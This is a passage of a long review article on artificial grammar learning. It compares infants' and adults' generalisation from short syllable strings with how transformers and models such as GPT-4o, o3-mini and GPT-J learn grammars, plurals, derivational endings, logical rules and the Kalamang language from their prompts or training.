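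They also suggested a simpler explanation, that learners notice where words repeat. Eight of the 20 strings from the grammar above contain an immediate repetition, such as *pel pel*, but none of the 20 from the other grammar does. An infant could have told the grammars apart by noticing only whether words sometimes came twice in a row.

That makes experiment 4 similar to the ABB task, in which the 650 infants of ManyBabies 3 showed no preference. Gomez and Gerken's infants were near the top of that study's age range and heard richer strings, so their success may be real. But there were only 16 of them, and their result was the weakest of the four. After extensive pilot testing, Gomez and Gerken had also required infants in this experiment to listen for at least 50 seconds during exposure, which excluded five.

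### Recognizing familiar fragments

In the other three experiments, infants could have relied on how familiar the parts of each string sounded. *Vot* occurs five times in the ten exposure strings of experiments 1 and 2, and *pel* follows it three times, so the transitional probability from *vot* to *pel* is 0.60. Doing the same for every pair gives each string an average:

| String | Legal? | Transitional probabilities | Average |
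|---|---|---|---|
| *vot jic rud tam* | Yes | 0.40, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.52 |
| *vot pel pel jic* | Yes | 0.60, 0.23, 0.38 | 0.41 |
| *pel tam rud* | Yes | 0.38, 0.27 | 0.33 |
| *vot tam pel rud jic* | No | 0, 0.18, 0, 0 | 0.05 |
| *pel tam rud tam* | No | 0.38, 0.27, 0.60 | 0.42 |

A listener who knew only the pairs would sort the first four strings correctly but wrongly accept *pel tam rud tam*. Each of its pairs is familiar, and its first and last words are allowed in those positions, but the grammar allows only another *rud* or the end of the string after *tam rud*. The string also scores higher than two of the legal strings.

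Gomez and Gerken did not test any strings like this. Every illegal string in experiments 2 and 3 contained at least one pair the infants had never heard, and every illegal string in experiment 1 began and ended with the wrong words. From these experiments, they claimed only that infants had learned which words can begin and end a string and which can follow each other.

Reber had claimed that adults learn more than pairs of letters, and Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, tested whether knowledge of pairs could explain those results too. Some psychology students studied 20 letter strings for ten minutes. Others studied only the separate pairs of letters from those strings, so they could not have learned how the pairs fit together. Both groups then judged whether the same new strings were grammatical. Excluding strings with an illegal first letter, which the pairs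 group could not detect, the students who studied whole strings got 59% right and those who studied pairs got 61%.

In a further experiment, everyone in the main groups studied whole strings. Perruchet and Pacteau scored the students by subtracting the percentage of legal strings they wrongly rejected from the percentage of illegal strings they correctly rejected, so random answers would score zero. The students scored 19.6 on illegal strings that contained an impermissible pair, but only 7.0 on strings that, like *pel tam rud tam*, had a permissible pair in the wrong place. Control groups who had studied random strings scored about zero on both. Knowledge of pairs therefore accounts for most, but not quite all, of what the students learned. The rest seemed to be mainly knowledge of which pairs can begin a string.

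Reber's main evidence against this view came from an anagram task. After studying some of a grammar's strings, people rearranged scrambled letters into new strings. The frequencies of the letter pairs they produced correlated with those in the grammar's full set of strings (0.72), but not with those in the strings they had studied (0.04). Perruchet and Pacteau pointed out that the scrambled letters came from the strings people had not studied. Those letters limited which pairs people could make, which pushed their answers toward the full set regardless of what they had learned.

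The objection becomes less damaging when the fragments are longer. In the grammar above, the last two words always determine the current state, if the beginning of the string counts as a word. *Rud* leads to state 2 after *jic* but to state 5 after *tam* or another *rud*. Someone who remembered every run of three words, including those at the edges, would therefore classify every string correctly, and no test with this grammar could distinguish that memory from knowledge of the states. That would require a grammar in which the relevant word can be any distance back. For example, strings that begin with *a* must end in *c*, and strings that begin with *b* must end in *d*, with any number of *x*s in between.

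*Exploring Variation Between Artificial Grammar Learning Experiments* (Trotter, Monaghan and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis of what affects performance more broadly, but it does not settle this question. It combined 156 effects from 66 articles on humans and other animals. The average effect size was 1.07 overall, 1.25 for human adults and 0.62 for children, though the children's figure rests on only 11 effects. There were signs of publication bias, and the keyword search missed some of the best-known studies, including Reber's from 1967.

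Effects were much larger in experiments that reused some exposure strings in the test, but reuse made no reliable difference among human adults or among children. Among birds it made an enormous difference, because of a single study. The larger overall effect may therefore not mean that learners mostly recognize whole strings. Trotter and colleagues did not record how familiar the fragments of the test strings were, so their analysis can't show how much of the average effect comes from familiarity with fragments.

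For adults, the only feature with a reliable influence was whether the grammar contained dependencies between non-adjacent words. Grammars with such dependencies produced effects 0.58 larger, the opposite of what one would expect if people learned only adjacent pairs. However, this was one of nine features tested, with a *p*-value of 0.027, and the experiments differed in many other ways.

### Transformers that learn a grammar from a prompt

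Researchers can test the fragment explanation more directly in a model, because they can give it thousands of grammars and inspect its internal activity. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, generated random finite-state grammars with 4 to 12 states and 4 to 18 symbols. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one grammar, about 380 symbols in all. They trained networks from random weights to predict the next symbol in such prompts, then tested them on grammars that had not appeared in training. The networks had to work out each new grammar from the prompt, because what they had stored about particular training grammars would not be enough.

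Akyürek and colleagues scored the networks in two ways. Accuracy was the share of positions at which the network's most likely symbol was legal. Total variation distance measured how far its probabilities were from the correct ones:

distance = ½ × sum over all symbols of |network's probability − true probability|

If *tam* and *rud* each have a true probability of 0.5, and the network gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and 1 is the worst possible score.

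Of the ten designs compared, transformers did best at every size of training set. Most of the others did worse than counting n-grams in the prompt unless they were trained on a very large amount of data. The gap was much less clear on an easier task in which the network only had to recall which symbol went with another.

#### How n-gram heads work

The ordinary induction heads described earlier match one previous token. In a transformer with eight layers and one attention head per layer, Akyürek and colleagues found a version that matches two. Heads in the second and third layers attend to preceding tokens, so the vector at each position includes the two tokens before it. A head in the fifth layer then finds where the two most recent tokens appeared earlier in the prompt in the same order, and attends to the token that came next.

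The infants' ten exposure strings show why the extra token matters. *Rud* occurs ten times, followed by *tam* six times, by *rud* once and by the end of the string three times. A head that matched only *rud* would therefore favour *tam*. But the next word is always *tam* after *jic rud* and never *tam* after *tam rud*. A head that matched both words would therefore not predict the final *tam* in *pel tam rud tam*, whereas a listener who knew only pairs would wrongly accept the string.

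Stronger evidence than these attention patterns comes from adding fixed n-gram heads to two of the weaker designs, RetNet and GLA, and training them on 2,500 grammars:

| Network | Accuracy | Distance from the true probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 93% | 0.20 |
| RetNet | 80% | 0.39 |
| RetNet with n-gram heads | 94% | 0.22 |
| GLA | 53% | 0.62 |
| GLA with n-gram heads | 95% | 0.21 |

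The added heads, which matched one, two and three preceding tokens, nearly eliminated the transformer's advantage. This suggests that the advantage came largely from looking up what had followed the same symbols earlier. A transformer can look back at any position, whereas a recurrent network has to compress the whole prompt into a state of limited size. N-gram heads also reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by up to 6.7% on ordinary text.

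#### How close the predictions are to n-gram counting

A plain n-gram count is unreliable when the last two symbols have occurred together only once or twice. Smoothing deals with this by also using shorter fragments. In its simplest form:

P(next symbol) = *a* × share after the last two symbols + *b* × share after the last symbol + *c* × share in the whole prompt

Here *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1, and each share is the proportion of times that the symbol occurred there. Akyürek and colleagues trained a small network to combine these three sets of proportions. They compared its predictions, and several others, with those of a 12-layer transformer over the first 100 symbols of each prompt.

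| Predictions compared with the transformer's | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Learned combination of n-gram proportions | 0.16 |
| Standard smoothed 3-gram model | 0.21 |
| Algorithm that tries to reconstruct the grammar's states | 0.31 |
| True probabilities | 0.36 |

The transformer's predictions were closer to those of n-grams than to those of a method that looks for hidden states. But the match was imperfect, with a distance of 0.16, so the transformer must also be doing something that this combination does not capture. Its distance from the true probabilities is weak evidence about its method, because even an ideal learner would be uncertain after so few symbols. Akyürek and colleagues know of no efficient way to calculate an ideal learner's predictions, so those might also resemble smoothed n-grams.

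The transformer's activity contained some information about the grammar's states. A classifier could use it to tell whether two positions came from the same state, and did so better than with activity from the other designs. But the attention heads did not favour positions with the same state. Recent symbols also carry a good deal of information about the state, as they do in the infants' grammar, so a network that stored only n-gram information could produce the classifier's result. The study covered only finite-state grammars. It left context-free grammars, which can nest phrases to any depth, for later work.

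### GPT-4o and o3-mini on tasks designed for people

Akyürek and colleagues trained their networks on many invented languages. Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, instead tested two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, on three experiments that other researchers had designed for people. The first concerned plural endings, and the other two concerned word order. Both models have long been superseded, so the results describe the technology of early 2025.

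#### Marker words

Short, frequent words such as *the* help listeners recognize what sort of word comes next. Virginia Valian and Seana Coulson studied this in 1988 with a language whose sentences had two phrases, each made up of a marker followed by a content word. In one version, the marker *alt* went with *deech* and five other words, and *erd* went with *hift* and five others. *Alt deech erd hift* and *erd hift alt deech* were therefore legal, but *alt hift erd deech* was not, because its markers were with the wrong words.

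People studied 24 sentences and judged 96. They made almost no errors on sentences with the wrong order or the wrong types of word, but had trouble with sentences that paired a marker with the wrong content word. They improved at this during the test when the language had only two, very frequent markers, but continued to struggle when it had four less frequent ones.

This pattern is hard to explain if people learn only pairs of words. *Alt hift* and *deech hift* were equally absent from the study sentences, so someone who judged sentences by whether their word pairs were familiar should have rejected both. People seem to have learned the general order, marker then content word, before they learned which marker went with which word. They could have recognized the markers by their frequency.

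The models' errors were quite different from people's. Neither model accepted an illegal sentence, whatever was wrong with it, but GPT-4o accepted only about 60% of the legal sentences, and o3-mini rejected nearly all of them. Half the sentences were legal, so GPT-4o judged about 80% of all sentences correctly, slightly better than people, and o3-mini only a little more than half. Neither model improved during the test or did better with frequent markers.

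When Ma and Xu asked the models how they had decided, o3-mini in many runs described comparing each sentence with the examples and rejecting any that did not match exactly. A model's description of its own method may be inaccurate, but this one fits the results. GPT-4o distinguished markers from content words in every run but never identified which markers went with which content words.

Remembering pairs would have been enough for a perfect score if the 24 sentences included every legal pair. The models' mistakes therefore don't show that they relied on familiar pairs. The models may only have set a very strict standard for answering "grammatical". When asked to correct illegal sentences, o3-mini corrected almost all of them by referring to the examples, so it could use information that its judgments did not reflect. Hu and colleagues' objection to asking models about grammaticality applies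 here, and comparing the probabilities of legal and illegal sentences would have been more informative.

#### Two finite-state grammars

The last experiment used two grammars from a 2020 study by Andrea Alamia and colleagues, one easier than the other. Changing one letter made a legal string illegal, as when *XXVJ* became *XXTJ*. Learners judged the strings one at a time and found out after each whether they were right. People judged 480 strings and the models 120.

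Like people, GPT-4o and o3-mini became more accurate as they went on and did better on the easier grammar. Afterwards, they also answered more questions correctly about the easier grammar than about the harder one. GPT-4o was somewhat more accurate than o3-mini.

Ma and Xu suggest that people and language models may learn sequences in fundamentally similar ways. Their two learning curves are weak evidence for this, because almost any learner improves with feedback and finds a complicated grammar harder than a simple one. Changing a letter in the middle of a string changes two pairs of adjacent letters, so a learner that counted pairs could show the same curves. The marker experiment was more informative because it compared different types of error, and the models and people performed differently on it.

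### Fragments in infants and in transformers

Both infants and transformers may rely on fragments. Gomez and Gerken's tests did not rule this out for infants, while the attention heads and predictions of Akyürek and colleagues' transformers provide positive evidence that those models used fragments of up to three symbols. The same may not be true of large models trained on ordinary text, which have other mechanisms as well.

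N-gram heads would fail after a change of vocabulary like the one in Gomez and Gerken's fourth experiment, just as ordinary induction heads fail on new tokens. The heads that Yang and colleagues found in Llama3-70B could still detect repetitions among the new words. If the infants relied on repetitions to transfer to the new vocabulary, those heads are the closest comparison.

The amount of practice also differs. Infants in these experiments heard roughly 100 words. One pass through the transformers' 2,500 training prompts covers nearly a million symbols, all from finite-state grammars, and training favors whatever method predicts them best. The transformers' preference for n-grams may reflect the random grammars they trained on. It is not evidence that infants, who have already heard speech for a year, arrive at the same method.

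A more decisive test would compare *pel tam rud rud* with *pel tam rud tam*, or use dependencies across any distance. This is easy with a model. With infants it would probably take a much larger study, since the students' score in Perruchet and Pacteau's experiment was only about a third as high when all the pairs were familiar. If infants' preference shrank in the same proportion, a laboratory would need roughly 125 infants instead of 16 for the same chance of detecting it.

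## How far a pattern is extended from a few examples

An infant who has heard *leledi*, *wiwidi*, *jijidi* and *dededi* could extend either a broad pattern (AAB with any third syllable) or a narrow one (AAB ending in *di*) to new strings. All four strings fit both patterns, so the choice between them depends on how the learner weighs the evidence.

### Strings that all end in *di*

Gerken (2006), in *Decisions, decisions*, gave nine-month-olds this choice. The strings came from the 1999 study's set of 16, which combined four A-syllables with four B-syllables. Some infants heard only the four strings ending in *di*, repeated for two minutes. Others heard *leledi*, *wiwije*, *jijili* and *dedewe*, which share the AAB pattern but not the ending. Half the infants in each group heard ABA versions instead, such as *ledile*. The table gives average looking times for groups of 16 infants, with examples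 of the test strings.

| Strings heard | Test strings | Looking at pattern-following strings | Looking at pattern-breaking strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied B-syllable | *kokoba*, *bakoba* | 13.51 s | 10.14 s |
| B-syllable always *di* | *kokoba*, *bakoba* | 10.74 s | 10.18 s |
| B-syllable always *di* | *kokodi*, *kodiko* | 9.33 s | 6.25 s |

The first and third differences were significant (p = 0.03 and 0.04). Gerken concluded that infants extended the broad pattern only when the B-syllable had varied, and otherwise learned where *di* belonged.

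The evidence for this contrast is weak. The preferences of the first two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.11), and Gerken excluded 17 of the 49 infants tested in those groups for looking too briefly. The third group could have succeeded just by noticing whether *di* came last or in the middle, without registering the repetition. The much larger ManyBabies 3 study also found no preference after varied strings.

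### Why four examples can favour the narrow pattern

A learner who expects examples to be a random sample of what a pattern allows has a reason to prefer the narrow pattern. If any syllable could come last, it would be a strange coincidence for all four strings to end in *di*. Bayes' rule puts a number on the coincidence:

odds of narrow over broad, after the examples = odds before × P(examples | narrow) / P(examples | broad)

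With the syllables in Gerken's set, the narrow pattern allows four strings, so each has a probability of 1/4. The broad pattern allows 16, so each has a probability of 1/16. For four independent examples:

P(examples | narrow) = (1/4)⁴ = 1/256

P(examples | broad) = (1/16)⁴ = 1/65,536

The examples are therefore 256 times as probable under the narrow pattern. An infant who at first thought the broad pattern ten times as likely would now favour the narrow one by about 26 to 1. A single example would be only 4 times as probable under the narrow pattern, so the preference for that pattern should strengthen as examples accumulate. Researchers call this the size principle because the narrow pattern gains its advantage by allowing fewer strings.

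The figure of 256 depends on there being four possible B-syllables, which infants who had heard only *di* could not have known. If they considered 20 syllables possible, the ratio would be 20⁴, or 160,000 to 1, but the preference would be in the same direction.

A counterexample has a much stronger effect. The narrow pattern gives *wiwije* a probability of zero, so hearing that string once should rule the pattern out, however many *di* strings came before. Gerken (2010), in *Infants use rational decision criteria for choosing among models of their input*, compares this to guessing the rule behind 80, 10, 200, 30 and 120. "Divisible by 10" looks better than "divisible by 2" until the next number is 58, which is divisible by 2 but not by 10.

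To test the prediction, Gerken played 18 nine-month-olds two minutes of *di* strings, but three of the last five strings had other B-syllables. These infants did extend the broad pattern to new syllables (p < 0.05). Another 18 heard two minutes of Andean music followed by the same last five strings and showed no reliable preference, so those five strings were not enough by themselves to produce the broad generalization.

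Ansgar Endress proposed a simpler explanation, in which infants expect a new string to match every regularity they have noticed. After the *di* strings, infants treat *kokoba* and *bakoba* alike because neither matches fully: *kokoba* lacks *di*, and *bakoba* lacks both *di* and the repetition. After varied strings, the repetition is the only regularity, so only *kokoba* matches. This explanation accounts for both of Gerken's studies without using probabilities.

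In *Throwing out the Bayesian baby with the optimal bathwater*, Frank (2013) objects that Endress has not specified which regularities infants notice. For example, the varied strings all ended in *di*, *je*, *li* or *we*, but infants apparently did not require one of those endings at test. Frank and Joshua Tenenbaum had built models that explicitly list the possible patterns and apply the size principle to them.

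Endress also tested the principle directly. Participants heard human syllables in an AAB or ABB pattern, then chose between human syllables that broke the pattern and monkey calls that followed it. They mostly chose the human syllables. Endress took this as evidence that people learn the most salient pattern rather than the most specific one. Frank replied that the sound of a monkey is a very strong cue, and that a good theory needs both salience and specificity. That seems right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a strong enough preference for a salient pattern can offset any advantage another pattern gains from being more specific.

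### One string, repeated

If the preference for a narrow pattern builds up over examples, infants might extend a broader one after hearing only one string. In *Surprise! Infants consider possible bases of generalization for a single input example* (2015), Gerken, Dawson and colleagues played nine-month-olds one string 16 times in about 21 seconds. Some heard *leledi* or its ABA version, *ledile*. Others heard *lelezhi* or *lezhile*, where *zh* is the consonant in the middle of *vision*. Each row of the table is a separate group of 20 infants.

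| String heard | Test strings | Looking at pattern-following strings | Looking at pattern-breaking strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *leledi* or *ledile* | No *di* | 9.89 s | 10.76 s |
| *leledi* or *ledile* | With *di* | 10.38 s | 11.98 s |
| *lelezhi* or *lezhile* | No *zhi* | 6.88 s | 6.78 s |
| *lelezhi* or *lezhile* | With *zhi* | 8.36 s | 6.92 s |

All the differences were significant except the one for infants who had heard *zhi* and were tested without it. Infants seem to have treated *di* as incidental and *zhi* as part of the pattern.

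Gerken and colleagues explain this by surprise. Bayes' rule can be rearranged to show how much an example should raise a learner's belief in a pattern:

belief after / belief before = P(example | pattern) / P(example)

The less probable an example is in general, the more support a pattern gets from accounting for it. Repeated syllables occur in fewer than 3% of the utterances in a large sample of English speech to children, and the *zh* sound occurs in fewer than 1% of words. An infant used to English should therefore look for a pattern that accounts for both, but it need not account for the consonant *d*, which is common.

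But *d*, the "common" consonant, begins only about 5% of syllables, so it is not obviously less surprising than a repetition. The account depends on what infants expect English to be like, and Gerken and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to predict in advance what will surprise infants. It is also hard to explain why infants preferred the pattern-breaking strings after *di* and the pattern-following ones after *zhi*. Gerken and colleagues tentatively suggest that a pattern with two surprising features is harder to learn, which would favour a familiarity preference, but they proposed this after seeing the results.

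If the *di* result is real, it also constrains the Bayesian explanation. If infants counted 16 repetitions of *leledi* as independent examples, the evidence would favour the narrow pattern by 4¹⁶ to 1, or more than four billion to 1. If they counted the repetitions as one example, it would favour that pattern by only 4 to 1, which an initial preference for the broad pattern could easily outweigh. For the Bayesian explanation to hold, infants would therefore have to count distinct strings rather than occurrences. Endress's explanation fits the *zhi* results well, but it would have to explain why infants who had heard *di* 16 times did not expect it again.

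### How many exceptions a rule can have

In these experiments, a single counterexample is enough to rule out a pattern, but rules in real languages often have many exceptions. English-speaking children hear *feet* and *children* and still learn to add *-s* to new nouns. In a 1958 experiment by Jean Berko, children who heard the invented verb *gling* gave its past tense as *glinged*, not *glung*.

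Children also use what they know about the rest of a language to decide how far to extend a pattern. Culbertson and Schuler describe an experiment in which Elizabeth Wonnacott taught five- to seven-year-olds a language with two particles that could follow a noun. Some children heard each noun with only one of the particles, while others heard every noun with both. The children later learned new nouns, each with only one particle. Those whose earlier nouns had occurred with both particles were more likely to use the new nouns with both.

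Charles Yang's Tolerance Principle gives an exact limit on exceptions. If a rule could apply to *N* words that a learner knows, the learner will adopt it only if

number of exceptions ≤ *N* / ln *N*

where ln is the natural logarithm. For nine nouns, 9 / ln 9 = 9 / 2.20, or about 4.1. A learner should therefore adopt a rule with four exceptions and reject one with five or six.

Yang derived the limit from the time it takes to find a word's form in memory. Without a rule, the learner searches a list of all the words, starting with the most common. With a rule, the learner first searches a list of exceptions and applies the rule if the word isn't there, so every regular word requires a search of the whole list of exceptions. Yang assumes that the second most common word is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. For nine words, a search without a rule then takes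 3.2 steps on average. A rule with four exceptions lowers the average to 3.1, and a rule with six raises it to 3.6. The formula approximates the number of exceptions at which searching with a rule takes as long as searching without one.

The proportion of exceptions a rule can have falls as the vocabulary grows, from 44% for nine words to 21% for 100. A child with a small vocabulary could therefore adopt a rule that would fail the test later.

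### Invented plurals in people and models

Kathryn Schuler, Yang and Elissa Newport tested the principle in 2016 with an invented language of nine nouns. Learners had to produce words, so the study used children and adults, not infants. They saw pictures with sentences such as *gentif mawg* ("there is a mawg") and *gentif mawgka* ("there are mawgs"). In one version, five nouns formed the plural with *-ka* and the other four each had their own ending. In the other version, three nouns took *-ka* and six were exceptions. After 72 sentences, learners had to give plurals for six new nouns.

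The three most common nouns took *-ka* in both versions, so even in the version where only a third of the nouns took *-ka*, most of the plurals that learners heard ended in it. A learner who counts nouns should therefore behave differently from one who counts occurrences.

Ma and Xu gave GPT-4o and o3-mini a written version, with short paragraphs instead of the pictures. The table shows how often each group used *-ka* on the new nouns and how common *-ka* was in the language.

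| | Four exceptions | Six exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns that took *-ka* | 56% | 33% |
| Plurals heard that ended in *-ka* | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| **Use of *-ka* on new nouns** | | |
| Children | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| Adults | 65% | 51.7% |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |

Children used *-ka* almost always or almost never, depending on the version, as the Tolerance Principle predicts. But they would have done the same if they had adopted any ending that most of the nouns took, since most nouns took *-ka* in only one version. Distinguishing these explanations requires a larger vocabulary. With 100 nouns and 30 exceptions, for example, a clear majority of nouns would take *-ka*, but the exceptions would exceed Yang's limit.

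The model o3-mini was closer to the adults than to the other human group. It also used *-ka* at a rate within three percentage points of the share of plurals that ended in *-ka*. Ma and Xu describe both the adults and o3-mini as matching probabilities, but the group averages don't show how individuals answered. Some adults used *-ka* every time and others rarely or never, and o3-mini's runs divided in the same way. An average of 65% can come from learners who each vary their answers or from learners who settle on different answers.

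GPT-4o did not closely resemble either group. Like children, it used *-ka* far less when there were more exceptions. But even with four exceptions, it used *-ka* less than half the time, whereas children nearly always used it. When asked about the patterns afterwards, GPT-4o never identified *-ka* as the regular ending, while o3-mini did in 17 of its 30 runs.

Ma and Xu ran each model only 15 times per version, five times on each of three orderings of the paragraphs. They set GPT-4o to choose its most probable answer every time, so runs with the same ordering were probably close to duplicates. The 19-point drop for o3-mini between versions was not significant (p = 0.25). If most of its runs were all-or-nothing, the margin of error on that drop is roughly 33 points either way. That margin is narrow enough to distinguish o3-mini from the children, whose use fell by 75 points, but too wide to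 establish that it learns as adults do. The human groups were also small, with about ten learners per version.

### Rules or analogy

The choice between counting words and counting occurrences also arises for models that have learned a real language during training. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) examines how English adjectives become nouns. Adjectives in *-able* usually take *-ity* (*availability*) and those in *-ish* take *-ness* (*selfishness*), but those in *-ive* and *-ous* can take either. The researchers invented 200 adjectives, such as *friquish* and *cormasive*, 50 with each ending. They then checked which noun GPT-J, an open model released in 2021, assigned a higher probability.

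They chose GPT-J because its training text is public, which let them fit two simpler models to the same words. One infers rules, such as "add *-ity* after *-tive*", and applies the most reliable rule that fits. The other stores the training words and chooses the noun ending used by the most similar ones. They fitted each model in two ways, counting every distinct word once or counting every occurrence. The table shows how often each version's choices matched GPT-J's.

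| Adjective ending | Rules, distinct words | Rules, occurrences | Analogy, distinct words | Analogy, occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| *-ish* | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| *-ive* | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| *-ous* | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The regular endings don't help us choose between the explanations, because all four versions make the same predictions. On the variable endings, analogy based on occurrences best matched GPT-J's choices. For example, GPT-J preferred *pepulativeness*, even though more of the similar words take *-ity*. In the training text, *manipulativeness* occurs 1,544 times and *manipulativity* only 26. But for *-ive*, rules based on occurrences were not significantly worse than analogy, so the evidence for analogy on new words comes mainly from *-ous*.

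Hofmann and colleagues also found that, even after regular endings such as *-ish*, GPT-J was more confident about nouns that occurred over 100 times in its training text than about those that occurred ten times or fewer. They argue that the frequency of each noun should not matter if GPT-J produced them by rule. This is good evidence that GPT-J stores individual nouns, but it could still remember common nouns and apply a rule to new ones.

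The researchers asked 22 native English speakers to choose nouns for the same adjectives and took the majority's choice as the standard. The simple analogy model that counted distinct words agreed with it on 76% of the *-ive* adjectives and 64% of the *-ous* ones. GPT-J agreed on 63% and 50%, and the newer GPT-4 on 44% and 40%, no better than guessing. GPT-J may use analogy as people do, but both language models matched people's choices on these two endings less often than the simple analogy model did. The headline of the University of Oxford's press release, *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’*, is therefore misleading.

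Hofmann and colleagues conclude that people generalize over distinct words and language models over occurrences. The results of the plural experiment fit this only partly. Children's answers followed the number of nouns, but adults' average was closer to the share of occurrences when there were six exceptions, and GPT-4o's use of *-ka* fell much more steeply than that share. The two studies also differed in how the words were learned. An adult choosing between *-ity* and *-ness* draws on thousands of known words, whereas an adult in the plural experiment has met nine nouns in one session. GPT-J had learned its nouns during training, while GPT-4o learned the plurals in context.

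### Logical rules from labelled objects

A learner may answer correctly without having found the right rule. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) examined this in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, using a task that Steven Piantadosi and colleagues had given to people. The *Journal of Memory and Language* accepted the Brown University study for February 2026, according to The Debrief's *Large Language Models Rival Humans in Learning Logical Rules, New Study Finds*.

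Learners see sets of one to five objects that differ in size, colour and shape, and decide which are "wudsy". They find out the correct answers after each of 25 sets. Of the 112 rules tested, 34 combine an object's own features using *and*, *or* and *not*, as in "blue or small". The other 78 depend on the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object". The models received written descriptions of the sets, and their prompts included the correct answers for earlier sets. The table gives accuracy over the last quarter of the objects.

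| | Rules about an object's own features | Rules that depend on the set |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |

These two models were among the best of the ten tested. Loo and colleagues ran each model only once on each list of objects, so small differences between models, or between a model and people, may be due to chance.

GPT-4 reached its accuracy without always finding the rule. On the simpler rules, when asked to state its rule before labelling each set, it labelled 96.3% of objects consistently with that statement. But its final statement was equivalent to the true rule only 44.1% of the time, compared with 82.4% for a Bayesian model that builds hypotheses from logical operators. GPT-4 tended to join descriptions of objects it had seen labelled wudsy. For "blue or small", it gave "small triangle or rectangle", which fitted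 70% of the earlier labels. It never ended with the right rule when the rule depended on the set. For example, it gave "small blue rectangle or triangle" for "the only blue object".

People may do something similar. Piantadosi's participants also described their rules, but too vaguely for anyone to judge how often their descriptions matched the true rule.

To compare mistakes object by object, Loo and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma-7B on people's answers, then compared its probability of calling each object in new lists wudsy with the share of people who had done so. The model's probabilities accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers, more than the Bayesian model's did. A version fine-tuned on the correct answers was more accurate but accounted for only 57.6%, so the close match did not come just from learning the rules well.

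The match might have come from habits specific to each rule, because the fine-tuning had covered all 112 rules. Leaving out 20 of them made no significant difference, but those 20 shared components with the remaining 92. Two further rules, based on whether an object's shape had the majority or the minority colour, shared no components with the 92. On these two, the fine-tuned model behaved almost exactly as it had before fine-tuning.

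## Whole unfamiliar languages given to a model in its prompt

Learning a whole language takes far more material than working out one word such as *wudsy*, because a language has thousands of words and many rules that apply together. Current models accept very long prompts, so researchers can supply a dictionary, hundreds of translated sentences or a whole grammar book, then test the model on new sentences.

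### Kalamang from one grammar book

Kalamang is a language of the Karas Islands in Indonesia. Ruder writes in *True Zero Shot MT* that it has fewer than 200 speakers and is essentially absent from training data. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used it for *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, supplying a 500-page grammar by the linguist Eline Visser, a word list and about 400 further sentence pairs.

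The grammar contains more than 1,000 example sentences with glosses that explain each part. One example begins *bal se sor=at na*. In the gloss, *bal* means "dog", *se* means roughly "already", *sor* means "fish", *=at* marks an object and *na* means "consume". An English translation follows the gloss.

Researchers score the translations with chrF, which compares short runs of characters in the model's output with those in a reference translation:

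chrF = 100 × 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

Here *P* is the share of the output's runs that also occur in the reference, and *R* is the share of the reference's runs that also occur in the output. If *P* is 0.4 and *R* is 0.5, the score is about 48. The related score chrF++ also compares single words and pairs of words. Neither score measures meaning directly, so "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold" loses points against the reference "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold". An entirely wrong translation usually scores about 10, because any two sentences share some letters.

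The first published result for translation into Kalamang was 45.8 chrF, according to *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025). A linguist who did the same task scored 57.0. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could fit the entire grammar in its prompt, later scored 59.1.

That lead over the human is too small to mean much. It is based on one person and 50 short, easy sentences. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) also points out that the linguist may have learned from some test sentences while translating others. Still, the model clearly gained a good deal from the prompt.

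### Sentence pairs or explanations

Aycock and colleagues separated the book's translated examples from its explanations to find out which helped. They gave different combinations to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than the one that scored 59.1, and measured chrF++ on 100 sentences.

| Materials in the prompt | Length in tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
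| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's translated examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Book's sentence pairs, word list and 400 more pairs | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The explanations made up more than four-fifths of the book but did not improve translation into English. When translating into Kalamang, the model scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book than with only its translated examples. This gap shrank to 0.7 points when Aycock and colleagues arranged the examples neatly with their glosses.

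The explanations alone doubled the score, but they also contain Kalamang words. Across all the prompts, the score closely followed the share of the test sentences' vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. Aycock and colleagues conclude that the explanations gave no significant advantage beyond the vocabulary they contain. Their analysis can't rule out a small one, because adding explanations to a prompt also adds vocabulary.

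The model could use grammatical information for another task, choosing between a real Kalamang sentence and a version with its words rearranged. It did best when given the translated examples plus a summary of the language's features, such as its word order. Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, also cite a study in which translation improved when experts rewrote grammar rules as computer code. So the problem may lie partly in how a reference grammar presents its rules.

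### Kalamang scores in 2026

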